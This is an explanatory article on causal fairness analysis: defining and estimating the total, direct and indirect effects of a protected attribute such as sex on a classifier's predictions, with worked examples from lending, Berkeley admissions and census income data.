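# Measuring the causal effect of a protected attribute on a classifier's predictions

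## What it means to set a protected attribute in a causal model

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example by approving or refusing a loan or flagging a bank transfer as suspicious. Anti-discrimination law restricts the role that characteristics such as race, sex and age may play in such decisions, and researchers call these characteristics protected attributes. The average treatment effect of a protected attribute on a classifier's predictions is how much the predictions would differ on average if everyone in a population had one value of the attribute rather than the other, along with whatever else would change as a result. The word "treatment" comes from experiments, where a researcher decides who gets the drug. Researchers can't assign sex or race this way, so they define the effect inside a causal model, an explicit set of assumptions about what causes what.

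Part of the interest in causal effects is legal. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) point out in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that a plaintiff in a disparate-treatment case has to show a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. A difference in rates between two groups does not establish that connection.

### Why the observed gap does not answer the question

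Suppose that a lender's model approves 66% of the men who apply and 36% of the women. Write A for sex (1 for men, 0 for women) and Ŷ for the model's prediction (1 for approve, 0 for refuse). The observed gap is the plain difference in average prediction between the groups:

E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0] = 0.66 − 0.36 = 0.30

Whether sex caused the 30-point gap depends on how the gap arose. The model may take sex as an input and rate women lower because of it. It may not take sex as an input but use salary, and employers may pay women less. Or the men who apply to this lender may be older, and the model may favour long credit histories. Sex is a cause of the gap in the first two cases but not in the third, because being a man does not make an applicant older.

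Equal rates are no more conclusive than unequal ones. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a system that decides which teachers to fire, where the attribute A is whether a teacher's class starts the year at a high level (A = 1) or a low one (A = 0). In rich neighbourhoods the system fires 25% of the teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. In poor neighbourhoods the figures are 1% and 2%. Half the schools are in each kind of neighbourhood, but 80% of classes in the rich areas start strong, against 20% in the poor areas. The observed firing rate is therefore 5.8% for both groups of teachers. If every teacher were given a weak class, regardless of neighbourhood, the system would fire 13% of them. If every teacher were given a strong class, it would fire about 4.4%. The high firing rate for weak classes in rich areas has little weight in the observed rates because few teachers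 are in that position.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The second pair of numbers answers a question about a change to the system, and a structural causal model gives such questions an exact meaning. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, follow the standard definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has observed variables, unobserved background factors with some probability distribution, and one function for each observed variable that produces its value from its causes and its background factors. For the lender, with Z for age and M for salary, the equations might be:

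- A = f_A(U_A)
- Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- M = f_M(A, Z, U_M)
- Ŷ = f(A, Z, M)

The U terms are the background factors, meaning everything about a person that the model doesn't explain. U_A and U_Z may be correlated, so age can differ between the sexes even though neither causes the other. Each equation assigns the value of its right-hand side to the variable on its left. Salary therefore depends on sex and age, but changing someone's salary doesn't change their sex or age.

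A causal graph is the same model without the formulas. It has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from every variable used in an equation to the variable that the equation determines. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because an arrow allows for a direct effect that may be zero, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect.

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the lender's model, do(A = 1) sets A to 1 for everybody. The salary equation now receives 1 as its input for everybody, so the women's salaries change, and the classifier uses the new salaries. Ages stay the same because A does not appear in the equation for Z. For a person with given background factors, the resulting prediction is the potential prediction under A = a, written Ŷ(a). Each person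 has two potential predictions, Ŷ(1) and Ŷ(0), and at most one corresponds to the life the person has actually led.

The average treatment effect is the difference between their averages over the whole population:

E[Ŷ | do(A = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 0)] = E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(0)]

Fairness researchers more often call it the total effect because it includes every causal path from A to Ŷ. It is an average, so opposite effects on different individuals can cancel out.

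A small linear model shows how "given that A equals a" parts company with "set A to a". Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, use three equations, here with simpler letters:

- Z = U_Z
- A = αZ + U_A
- Y = βA + γZ + U_Y

The background factors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting A to a removes the second equation, so the average of Y becomes βa. By contrast, observing that A equals a gives evidence about Z, since a high A tends to come with a high Z when α is positive. The average of Y among cases where A equals a is therefore (β + αγ/(1 + α²))a. If α = γ = 1 and β = 0, A has no effect on Y, yet the average of Y rises by half a unit for each unit of A in the data.

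The surplus has a name. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap always equals the total effect plus a spurious part, made up of the differences between observing each value of A and setting it:

spurious part = (E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 1)]) − (E[Ŷ | A = 0] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 0)])

For the fired teachers, the total effect of a strong class is about −8.6 percentage points and the spurious part is +8.6, so the two cancel and the gap vanishes.

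One objection is that nobody can set a person's sex or race. Plecko and Bareinboim grant that nobody intends to do so literally, but reply that the quantity is still well defined once a model is given. That is correct, but the model then has to be justified. Loftus and colleagues concede that definitions of causation tend to be circular, because it is hard to define an intervention without using causal notions. They therefore treat interventions as a primitive, much as geometry treats points. It remains disputed whether "setting race" refers to anything definite enough to serve as such a primitive.

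### The classifier as an equation that the auditor knows

The last equation in the lender's model is the classifier itself, and whoever holds the classifier can run it on any input. This makes the lender's problem easier in one respect than most causal questions in social science, which involve equations that nobody has seen. In the notation of *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026), the equations for the attribute and the other inputs all contain unobserved factors, but the equation for Ŷ contains none because the prediction is a fixed function of its inputs. (A classifier with some randomness in its output needs one more term, whose distribution an auditor can learn by repeating the query.) *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) represents the predictor in the causal graph as a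 node with its inputs as parents and no children.

The auditor does not know how A affects those inputs. For example, querying the classifier cannot reveal what the women in the data would have earned had they been men.

The last equation produces Ŷ, not Y, the real event or decision that the classifier was built to predict. An attribute's effect on one can differ greatly from its effect on the other. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a firm whose human recruiters hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones, with nothing but gender to tell applicants apart. The most accurate score is then 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the firm turns the score into a decision with a threshold of 0.5, it hires every man and no woman. Gender's effect is 2 percentage points on the outcome Y but 100 points on the prediction Ŷ.

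### The field, the attribute and the cue

"Change the applicant's sex" can mean several things, and audits that use the same words may measure different quantities.

The simplest is an input flip. The auditor changes the recorded value of A in the classifier's input, holds every other input fixed and runs the classifier again. No causal model is necessary. Setting the attribute itself, do(A = a), requires one, because the consequences of A have to travel through salary and whatever else A affects. To see the difference in numbers, let the lender's model approve these shares of applicants, and let its remaining inputs have the same distribution in all four groups:

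| | Low salary | High salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 20% | 60% |
| Men | 30% | 90% |

Suppose that 40% of women and 60% of men earn a high salary, that men and women apply in equal numbers, and that nothing confounds the comparison. These figures reproduce the approval rates of 36% for women and 66% for men. Flipping the recorded sex raises the women's approval rate by 18 points and lowers the men's by 22, so the average effect of the input flip is 20 points. The total effect is 30 points. The flip leaves out the part that arises because women would earn more if they were men.

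Suppose the lender now deletes the sex field and retrains, and the new model approves 25% of low earners and 75% of high earners regardless of sex. The input flip has an effect of exactly zero, as it does for any model that does not take A as an input. The total effect is still 10 points, because 60% of applicants would have a high salary if everyone were set to male, but only 40% would if everyone were set to female. The total effect could be far larger if the inputs depended strongly enough on A.

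Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give an example of this sort, using data they generated to contain a bias against women. A bank approves an application if annual salary plus five times the account balance exceeds 225,000. One rejected woman has a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. When Alvarez and Ruggieri set her gender to male and carry the change through their equations, her salary becomes 50,796 and her balance 13,852. Her total rises from about 70,000 to about 120,000, still well short of the threshold. Other women are close enough to the threshold that the same change turns a rejection into an approval. The bank's rule doesn't use gender, so flipping only the gender input would show no effect for any of these women.

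In *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), Álvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two kinds of comparison, *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) and *mutatis mutandis* (with the appropriate adjustments made). In their example, a university refused Clara tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 and was also refused, so all else equal there is no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood reduces academics' publication output more than fatherhood does. If the difference is about six papers, her proper comparator might be Vincent, who published 18 and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not say that the first comparison is wrong. It concerns how the university treats a publication record, while the second also includes the processes that produced the record.

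The remaining option is to set a cue, a signal of the attribute to a decision-maker or a model, such as a first name, a pronoun or a photograph. An auditor can do this when the input is free text with no field for sex. A name is usually causally downstream of the attribute, since parents choose it with the child's sex in mind. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) therefore treats names and addresses, like education and experience, as variables through which race or sex can affect a résumé's score. Swapping only the name isolates the response to that signal. Salary, schooling and employment history stay the same, so the result can be zero even when the total effect is large, as with an input flip. The result can also overstate the effect if the name signals something besides the attribute, such as social class.

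### The standard fairness model

Drawing a complete causal graph for a real lender would mean deciding how dozens of variables affect one another. Plecko and Bareinboim use a template that avoids most of this work, the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into a few groups and leaves the relations inside each group open. For a classifier the groups are:

- the protected attribute, A;
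- the confounders, Z, which are associated with A without being caused by it and which also affect the prediction;
- the mediators, M, which A affects and which in turn affect the prediction;
- the prediction, Ŷ.

Arrows run from both A and Z to M and Ŷ, and from M to Ŷ. A dashed, two-headed arc between A and Z shows that they may share unobserved causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies this graph to a recidivism score, with race as the attribute, birthplace as the confounder and prior criminal record as the mediator.

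Classifying a variable as a confounder (Z) or a mediator can change the measured effect. Plecko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas Yu and colleagues treat an applicant's state of residence as a mediator. If race has influenced where people live, treating residence as a confounder excludes race's influence through residence from the total effect. Researchers also disagree about whether a difference that runs only through Z can count as discrimination. Loftus and colleagues argue that it does not, because A does not cause the prediction in that case. They hold that anyone who finds such a difference unfair should treat the confounder itself as a protected attribute.

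With the mediators marked off, the total effect splits into two parts. Write Ŷ(a, M(a′)) for the prediction when the classifier receives the attribute value a but the mediators take the values they would have had under a′. The natural direct effect changes A for the classifier only and leaves the mediators as they would be under A = 0:

NDE = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect holds A at 1 for the classifier and changes only the mediators:

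NIE = E[Ŷ(1, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(1, M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the Ŷ(1, M(0)) terms cancel. For the lender's original model, Ŷ(1, M(0)) is the prediction for applicants who have women's salaries but whom the classifier treats as men, and the classifier approves 54% of them. The direct effect is 54 − 36 = 18 percentage points, the indirect effect is 66 − 54 = 12, and the total is 30. The retrained model has no sex field, so its direct effect is zero and its entire 10-point effect is indirect.

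The direct effect here is 18 points, the same as the input flip among women, because women's actual salaries are their salaries under A = 0. The flip among men gave 22 points because it uses men's salaries. An input flip averaged over everyone therefore mixes two direct effects with different baselines. These effects are equal whenever the classifier's response to A is the same at every level of the mediators.

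The formulas above follow Multerer and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, but conventions vary between papers. Plecko and Bareinboim take the indirect effect in the opposite direction, so it has the opposite sign and they subtract it. Makhlouf and colleagues hold A at 0 for the classifier while the mediators change. With the lender's figures, this gives an indirect effect of 8 points instead of 12, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 26 points, 4 short of the total effect. Those 4 points come from the interaction between A and salary. In this model, a high salary helps men more than it helps women, and that extra benefit appears only when A and salary change together.

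### What the effect needs in order to be computable

A causal quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions fix its value. Data alone almost never suffice, since models with different causal effects can generate exactly the same observations. The estimates in this field rest on some version of the following assumptions:

- The intervention is well defined, so that "set A to 1" refers to one change, or to versions of it that would all have the same effect on the prediction.
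- There is no interference between cases: one person's attribute does not alter another person's inputs or prediction.
- Once the analyst has taken the measured confounders into account, there are no hidden common causes of the attribute and the classifier's other inputs.
- Positivity holds, meaning that every kind of person compared occurs in both groups.
- The process that selected cases into the data has not distorted the relation between the attribute and the inputs.
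- The intervention leaves all the other equations unchanged.

If every worker really were a man, employers would presumably set wages differently, and the salary equation would no longer hold. The total effect does not account for this change. It measures how being a man rather than a woman affects salary under the way employers set wages now.

Access to the classifier makes some of the others less demanding. Under the standard fairness model, with Z and M standing for all the inputs other than A, the average prediction under an intervention is

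E[Ŷ | do(A = a)] = Σ f(a, z, m) · P(m | a, z) · P(z)

with the sum running over all values z and m. The auditor can compute f directly, even for combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. There can be no hidden common cause of salary and the prediction, because nothing reaches the prediction except through the inputs. Only P(m | a, z) and P(z) have to come from data, and statisticians have several ways of estimating them. Positivity then matters only for the relation between A and the mediators: there must be both men and women at each age, or the data contain nothing about what one of the two would earn.

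Knowing the classifier does not help an auditor correct for selection bias. Suppose the lender's records cover only people who chose to apply, and low-paid men apply less often than low-paid women. Then P(m | a, z) among applicants overstates the effect of being a man on salary.

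## University admissions: an effect computed by hand

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. In 1975 Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the applications by department. Few departments had a statistically significant difference in admission rates between the sexes, and about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. After allowing for this, they found a small bias in favour of women.

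Plečko and Bareinboim turn the case into a causal model with three equations, so calculating the effect of sex on admission takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The model is an illustration and leaves out most of what happened at Berkeley. It reproduces the 14-percentage-point gap in the university's six largest departments, not the gap across the whole campus.

### The six largest departments

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) report in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* that these six departments admitted 45% of the 2,691 men and 30% of the 1,835 women who applied, a difference of about 14 points before rounding. Two of the departments admitted more than 60% of applicants of each sex. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to those two.

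Freedman and colleagues then ask what the admission rates would be if both sexes had applied to the same mix of departments. They average each sex's departmental admission rates, weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants. The men's average becomes 39% and the women's 43%, so the gap reverses.

The answer depends on the mix of departments, however. When weighted by the number of women who applied to each department, the men's admission rates average 30%, the same as the women's. The women's 4-point lead in the other comparison comes mostly from one department, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men but had only 108 female applicants. Both comparisons estimate a direct effect of sex, with different baselines. The one that uses the women's departments is the natural direct effect, provided nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of department and the decision.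 It is about zero, and Plečko and Bareinboim's model has no direct effect either.

### Setting sex, one equation at a time

Let A be sex (1 for men, 0 for women), M the department (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and Y the admission decision. The model is:

- A = 1 with probability 0.5
- M = 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2A
- Y = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.7M

Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to a science department. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the difference to social pressures. Science departments admit 80% of their applicants and arts departments 10%, regardless of sex. The chance element in the second equation represents an applicant's natural inclination towards science, and the one in the third represents the impression the applicant makes at interview.

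To compute the effect of do(A = 1), go through the equations in order:

1. Replace the first equation with A = 1.
2. The second equation now sends everyone to science with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.
3. The third equation is unchanged, so the admission rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Under do(A = 0) the probability of applying to science is 0.5, and the admission rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The total effect of sex on admission is therefore 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14. A shorter route to the same number is to multiply the 0.2 by which sex shifts the choice of department by the 0.7 that separates the two admission rates. (The model matches Berkeley's gap but not its levels, which were about 15 points lower for both sexes.)

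To compute the direct effect, we set A = 1 in the admissions equation but keep the departments applicants would have chosen under A = 0. The equation doesn't contain A, so the admission rate stays at 0.45 and the direct effect is zero. When the departments change too, the rate rises to 0.59, so the indirect effect through the choice of department is 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14, which is the entire effect.

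The model also determines what would happen to each applicant if only their sex changed, with their inclination and interview impression held fixed. 45% of applicants would get in either way, 41% would fail either way, and 14% would get in as men but not as women. Those 14% would choose science only as men, and they interview well enough for a science department but not for an arts one. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that observational data can never reveal the 45% figure, since nobody applies both as a man and as a woman.

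In their version of the story, a group of applicants sues the university for sex discrimination, citing the 14-point gap as evidence. The applicants' data scientists propose a rival model with the same first two equations, but with an admission probability of 0.1 + 0.14A, regardless of department. This model also has a 14-point gap and a total effect of 0.14, but the whole effect is direct. If it were correct, the university would be admitting people on the basis of sex alone.

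So neither the observed gap nor the total effect can establish that an institution takes sex into account, as Plečko and Bareinboim prove in general. A nonzero natural direct effect would establish that it does, given the causal model's assumptions. In this lawsuit, the court could tell the two models apart without much theory by checking admission records by department. Under the rival model, both kinds of department admit 24% of men and 10% of women, while under the true model, science departments admit 80% of each sex.

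### A classifier that knows only the department

Everything so far concerns Y, the university's own decision. Suppose the university now trains a classifier on its past decisions to predict who will get in, with the department as the only input. The best possible score is the admission rate of the applicant's department, 0.8 for science and 0.1 for arts. For a yes-or-no prediction, the university can cut the score at 0.5, which predicts admission for every science applicant and rejection for every arts applicant.

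| | Everyone set to male | Everyone set to female | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admission rate | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Average score | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Share with predicted admission | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Sex has the same total effect on the classifier's score as on the real decisions, but its effect on the yes-or-no prediction is almost 50% larger. Flipping sex in the input would show no effect on either the score or the prediction, because the classifier has no field for sex.

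The cut enlarges the effect because it widens the gap between departments. A science applicant's chance of admission is 0.7 higher than an arts applicant's, but the prediction is 1 higher. Sex shifts 20% of people from one kind of department to the other, and each of them gains 1 instead of 0.7.

Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* analyses how thresholding a score can widen a difference between groups. In its hiring example, a 2-point difference became a 100-point one. The paper defines the margin complement as the prediction after thresholding minus the original score. In the admissions example, this is +0.2 for science applicants, whose 0.8 becomes 1, and −0.1 for arts applicants, whose 0.1 becomes 0. Its average is 0.11 if everyone is male and 0.05 if everyone is female. Thresholding therefore adds 0.06 to the 0.14 difference already present in the scores.

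They call an increase of this kind bias amplification, and they prove that the same calculation can be done separately for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap. They also prove that, under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, an optimal score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts. An auditor can then divide a classifier's effect into a part already present in the real outcomes and a part added by applying a threshold to the score.

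The result about inheritance holds only if the score makes the best use of all the variables, including the protected attribute. In the university's model, ignoring sex doesn't make the classifier less accurate, because sex adds no information once the department is known. In the rival model, ignoring sex makes it much less accurate. The best score from department alone is about 0.18 for science and 0.15 for arts, and the total effect of sex on the score is only about 0.6 of a percentage point, although sex changes real admissions by 14 points. Sex can therefore have almost no effect on the score of a classifier that ignores it, even when the classifier learned from openly discriminatory decisions.

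A threshold can also shrink an effect, which Plecko and Bareinboim call bias amelioration. If the university required a score of 0.9, the classifier would predict rejection for everybody and the total effect would be zero. Any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.8 gives a total effect of 0.20. Real scores take many more values than two, so the effect can change at many points as the threshold moves. An audit should therefore use the threshold that the institution applies.

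Whether the extra 6 points are acceptable is partly a legal question. American discrimination law lets an organisation use a factor that disadvantages one group if the factor is relevant enough to its work, a defence called business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions of it. Under weak business necessity, a classifier may reproduce the effect that exists in the outcome, but the cut may not add to or subtract from that effect. Under strong business necessity, the cut's contribution is unrestricted. If a court accepted the choice of department as a legitimate factor, the university could defend 14 points under the weak version and all 20 under the strong one. If the court rejected it, the university could not defend even the original 14 points.

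The classifier could meet the weak version by predicting admission for a random 80% of science applicants and a random 10% of arts applicants. This would bring the effect back to 0.14 but reduce the share of correct predictions from 84% to about 74%, which would give the university a reason to resist.

Plecko and Bareinboim found the same thing in real intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with a classifier that selects the half of patients at highest risk for closer monitoring. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than White patients to receive this care, while the indirect and spurious effects worked in the opposite direction. For all three effects, the cutoff added to the difference already present in the outcome. Its contribution to the direct effect was large for only a small minority of patients, presumably those near the cutoff.

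### Why the effect equals the observed gap

In the three-equation model, 59% of the men and 45% of the women get in. The interventions produced the same two rates, so the total effect equals the observed gap. The same holds for the classifier, which predicts admission for 70% of the men and 50% of the women.

The model assigns sex by a fair coin flip, so the men are a random half of the population, like the treatment group in a randomised trial. On average, they have the same inclinations and make the same impression at interview as the women. Looking at the men therefore gives the same result as setting everyone to male. In Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition, the spurious part is zero.

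Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, use this equality in an example with 12 invented university applicants. A classifier admits four of the six men and three of the six women. Gender and the prediction have no common causes in their causal graph, so they take the difference between the two admission rates, about 17 percentage points, as the total effect. They also suppose that flipping the gender field changes the prediction for only one of the 12 applicants (8%), a woman with a high test score who applied to mathematics. With real applicants, a difference of one admission between groups of six could easily be due to chance.

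With a graph like this one, the causal calculation gives the same number the analyst already had, but the analyst can now justify calling it an effect. The calculation becomes important when someone asks which path the effect takes, as the court had to, or when there is a confounder, such as age in the lender's case.

The equality is less certain at Berkeley than in the model. Even if sex is random at birth, people choose whether to apply to graduate school, and men and women may make that choice differently.

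### When departments change their rules

The university currently admits 52% of its applicants. It would admit 59% under do(A = 1) and 45% under do(A = 0). The rate can rise to 59% because the model has no limit on places, and the admissions equation stays the same however many people apply.

Suppose instead that each department has a fixed number of places and always fills them. Out of every 100 applicants, 60 now apply to science and 48 of them get in, while 40 apply to arts and 4 get in. If the number of applicants to a department changes, the department has to raise or lower its admission rate:

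| | Apply to science | Science admission rate | Apply to arts | Arts admission rate | Admitted in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 60 | 80% | 40 | 10% | 52 |
| Everyone set to male | 70 | 69% | 30 | 13% | 52 |
| Everyone set to female | 50 | 96% | 50 | 8% | 52 |

The total effect of sex on admission is now exactly zero, but the observed gap is still 14 points. The two differ even though there is still no confounder, because one person's sex now affects other people's chances of admission. This violates the assumption of no interference.

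It would be odd to conclude that sex makes no difference at this university. If a single woman had been a man, and everyone else had stayed the same, the admission rates would hardly have moved, and her chance of admission would have been 14 points higher. This is the more sensible reading of the original 0.14: it is the average result of changing one applicant at a time. It doesn't predict what would happen if the whole applicant pool became male. For that, the analyst would have to write the limit on places into the admissions equation. The second equation might need work too, since some applicants would presumably avoid science once it became harder to get into. (Some philosophers go further and doubt that sex or race can be separated from the rest of such a model at all.)

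A fixed number of places is less of a problem for the classifier's own equation, because the classifier is a program that predicts admission for every science applicant, however many there are. As long as men and women choose departments as before, the total effect on its predictions remains 0.20.

If the university trained a new classifier in each of the two imagined worlds, the average score would be 0.52 in both, and the effect on the score would disappear. But science departments would still admit more than half of their applicants in both worlds, and arts departments far fewer, so with the cut at 0.5 the new classifiers would make the same predictions as the old one. The effect on the predictions would still be 20 points, and all of it would now come from the cut.

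## Income prediction from census records: estimating the effect from data

The probabilities were given in the admissions example, but an auditor with real records has to estimate them. A standard dataset for this is the Adult income data, taken from the 1994 US census database. Its 48,842 records have 14 columns, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours and marital status, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About three quarters of the people earn less than that and about two thirds are men, according to *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025). Islam and colleagues report that 32% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners.

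A classifier trained on these records will tend to predict a high income for a larger share of men than of women. To estimate the total effect, the auditor has to estimate the average prediction under do(A = 1) and do(A = 0). The three standard methods for doing this rely on the same causal assumptions but model different things.

### The adjustment formula

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, derive the simplest estimate in three steps:

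1. Split the population by the confounders. The average of Ŷ(a) is the average within each value z, weighted by how common z is: E[Ŷ(a)] = Σ E[Ŷ(a) | Z = z] · P(z). This is always true.
2. Assume that A has no hidden common causes with the classifier's other inputs. Among people with the same z, those who have A = a are then representative of the rest, so E[Ŷ(a) | Z = z] = E[Ŷ(a) | A = a, Z = z].
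3. For people who really have A = a, the potential prediction is the prediction they got, so the hypothetical Ŷ(a) becomes the recorded Ŷ.

The result is the adjustment formula:

E[Ŷ | do(A = a)] = Σ E[Ŷ | A = a, Z = z] · P(z)

The observed average for a group uses the same formula, with P(z | a) in place of P(z). Adjustment therefore keeps the group's average prediction at each z but replaces its own mix of confounders with the whole population's. Mediators don't appear in the formula because E[Ŷ | A = a, Z = z] already averages over the jobs and salaries of people with that a and z.

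Suppose a classifier flags 400 of 1,000 people for a check on their declared income, and age is the only confounder:

| | People | Flagged | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, A = 1 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Young, A = 0 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Old, A = 1 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Old, A = 0 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The classifier flags 240 of the 500 people with A = 1 and 160 of the 500 with A = 0, so the observed gap is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. Half the population is young, so the age-adjusted averages are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 for A = 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 for A = 0. The effect is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, and the other 0.06 of the gap arises because people with A = 1 are more often young.

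Here the analyst has to model the average prediction for every combination of A and Z. Counting is enough when Z is just two age groups. With a dozen confounders, most combinations are rare, so the analyst fits a regression, and if it has the wrong functional form, the estimate is wrong too.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The second method leaves the predictions alone and models the attribute instead. For each person, the analyst estimates the probability of having the A value they have, given their confounders, and weights the person by one over that probability. (Statisticians call the probability of A = 1 given the confounders the propensity score.)

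In the example, 60% of young people have A = 1, so each young person with A = 1 gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Only 40% of old people have A = 1, so each old person with A = 1 gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 300 young people with A = 1 then represent all 500 young people, and the 200 old people with A = 1 represent all 500 old people. The weighted number of flags is 180 × 1.67 + 60 × 2.5 = 450, which is 0.45 of the population. For A = 0, the weights are 2.5 for young people and 1.67 for old people. The total is 100 × 2.5 + 60 × 1.67 = 350, or 0.35 of the population, so the difference is again 0.10.

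Weighting requires no assumption about how age influences the predictions, but it fails when the model of the attribute is wrong. For example, if the analyst assumed that everyone had a 50% chance of A = 1, every weight would be 2 and the estimate would be 0.16, the raw gap. The estimate also becomes unstable when some probabilities are close to zero, because a few people get very large weights.

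*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) applies weighting to the Adult data with sex and race as protected attributes. It uses a published causal graph to identify a back-door adjustment set, which is a set of variables that blocks the non-causal paths between the attribute and the prediction and contains nothing that the attribute affects.

### The doubly robust estimator

An analyst who has built both models can combine them. Let m(a, z) be the outcome model, which estimates the average prediction for people with A = a and Z = z, and let e(a, z) be the estimated probability of A = a given z. For each person, compute

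m(a, Z) + [1 if A = a, otherwise 0] / e(a, Z) × (Ŷ − m(a, Z))

and average the result over everybody. The first term is the adjustment formula's guess. The second takes the people who really have A = a, measures how far the guess missed their predictions, and weights those misses up to the whole population.

Now suppose the outcome model is badly wrong and puts the flag rate at 0.4 for everyone, whatever their age or group. On its own it would imply an effect of zero. With the right weights, the correction repairs it:

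- For A = 1, the model expects 120 flags among the 300 young people and there are 180, so it misses 60. It expects 80 among the 200 old people and there are 60, a miss of −20. The correction is (60 × 1.67 − 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.05, and the average is 0.45.
- For A = 0, the misses are 20 among the young and −60 among the old. The correction is (20 × 2.5 − 60 × 1.67) / 1,000 = −0.05, and the average is 0.35.

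The effect is 0.10, as before. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the misses in each cell add up to zero, so it doesn't matter what the weights multiply. The estimator fails only when both models do:

| Outcome model | Weights | Adjustment | Weighting | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 for everyone | Right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
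| Right | 2 for everyone | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 2 for everyone | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The combination also helps when both models are a little wrong, as they usually are in practice. Its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller.

The correction works only if the models' errors reflect how they perform on new records. A flexible model such as a random forest can come close to memorising the records it was fitted to, so its errors on them are close to zero and the correction disappears. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, computes the expression above for the people in the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. Yu and colleagues estimate effects on résumé scores this way, averaging the estimates from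 the separate splits.

### When one kind of person is missing

None of these methods can make up for a violation of positivity. Suppose all 500 old people in the example had A = 1, with the same 30% flag rate. The adjustment formula then needs the flag rate of old people with A = 0, but there are no such people. Weighting still gives an estimate, using only the 200 young people with A = 0. Their weighted total is 250 flags, which gives an average of 0.25, so the effect appears to be 0.20. But the missing rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect could be anything from −0.30 to 0.20. The doubly robust estimator would use the outcome model's prediction for old people with A = 0, which is a guess based on the young people.

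Having very few old people with A = 0 is almost as bad as having none. If there were only one, that person would get a weight of 500 and represent half the population. The estimate would be about 0.20 if the classifier didn't flag them and about −0.30 if it did.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of a hiring pool in which every woman has a PhD and every man has only a master's degree. No amount of such data can separate the effect of gender from that of the degree. The Adult data contain a similar case in the "relationship" column, which records a person's role in the household. Apart from a few apparent errors, everyone listed as "husband" is a man and everyone listed as "wife" is a woman.

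An analyst can drop the people who have no counterpart in the other group, but the effect then describes a smaller population. The analyst can also merge categories, but this treats everyone in a merged category as alike. Yu and colleagues merged rare categories into broader ones after finding that the rare ones made their estimates unstable, because such categories can be spread unevenly across the splits.

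### Which columns the analyst may adjust for

The same numbers could describe a different example, in which A is sex, with 1 for men, a flag means a predicted high income, and the two strata are people in managerial jobs and people in other jobs, rather than young and old people. Every estimator above would give the same output. But sex affects what job a person has, so the job is a mediator. With no confounder, the total effect is now 0.16. The adjusted figure of 0.10 is the direct effect, and the remaining 0.06 is the effect through the job. The table can't distinguish this case from the original one, so the analyst has to know that sex affects a person's job but not their age.

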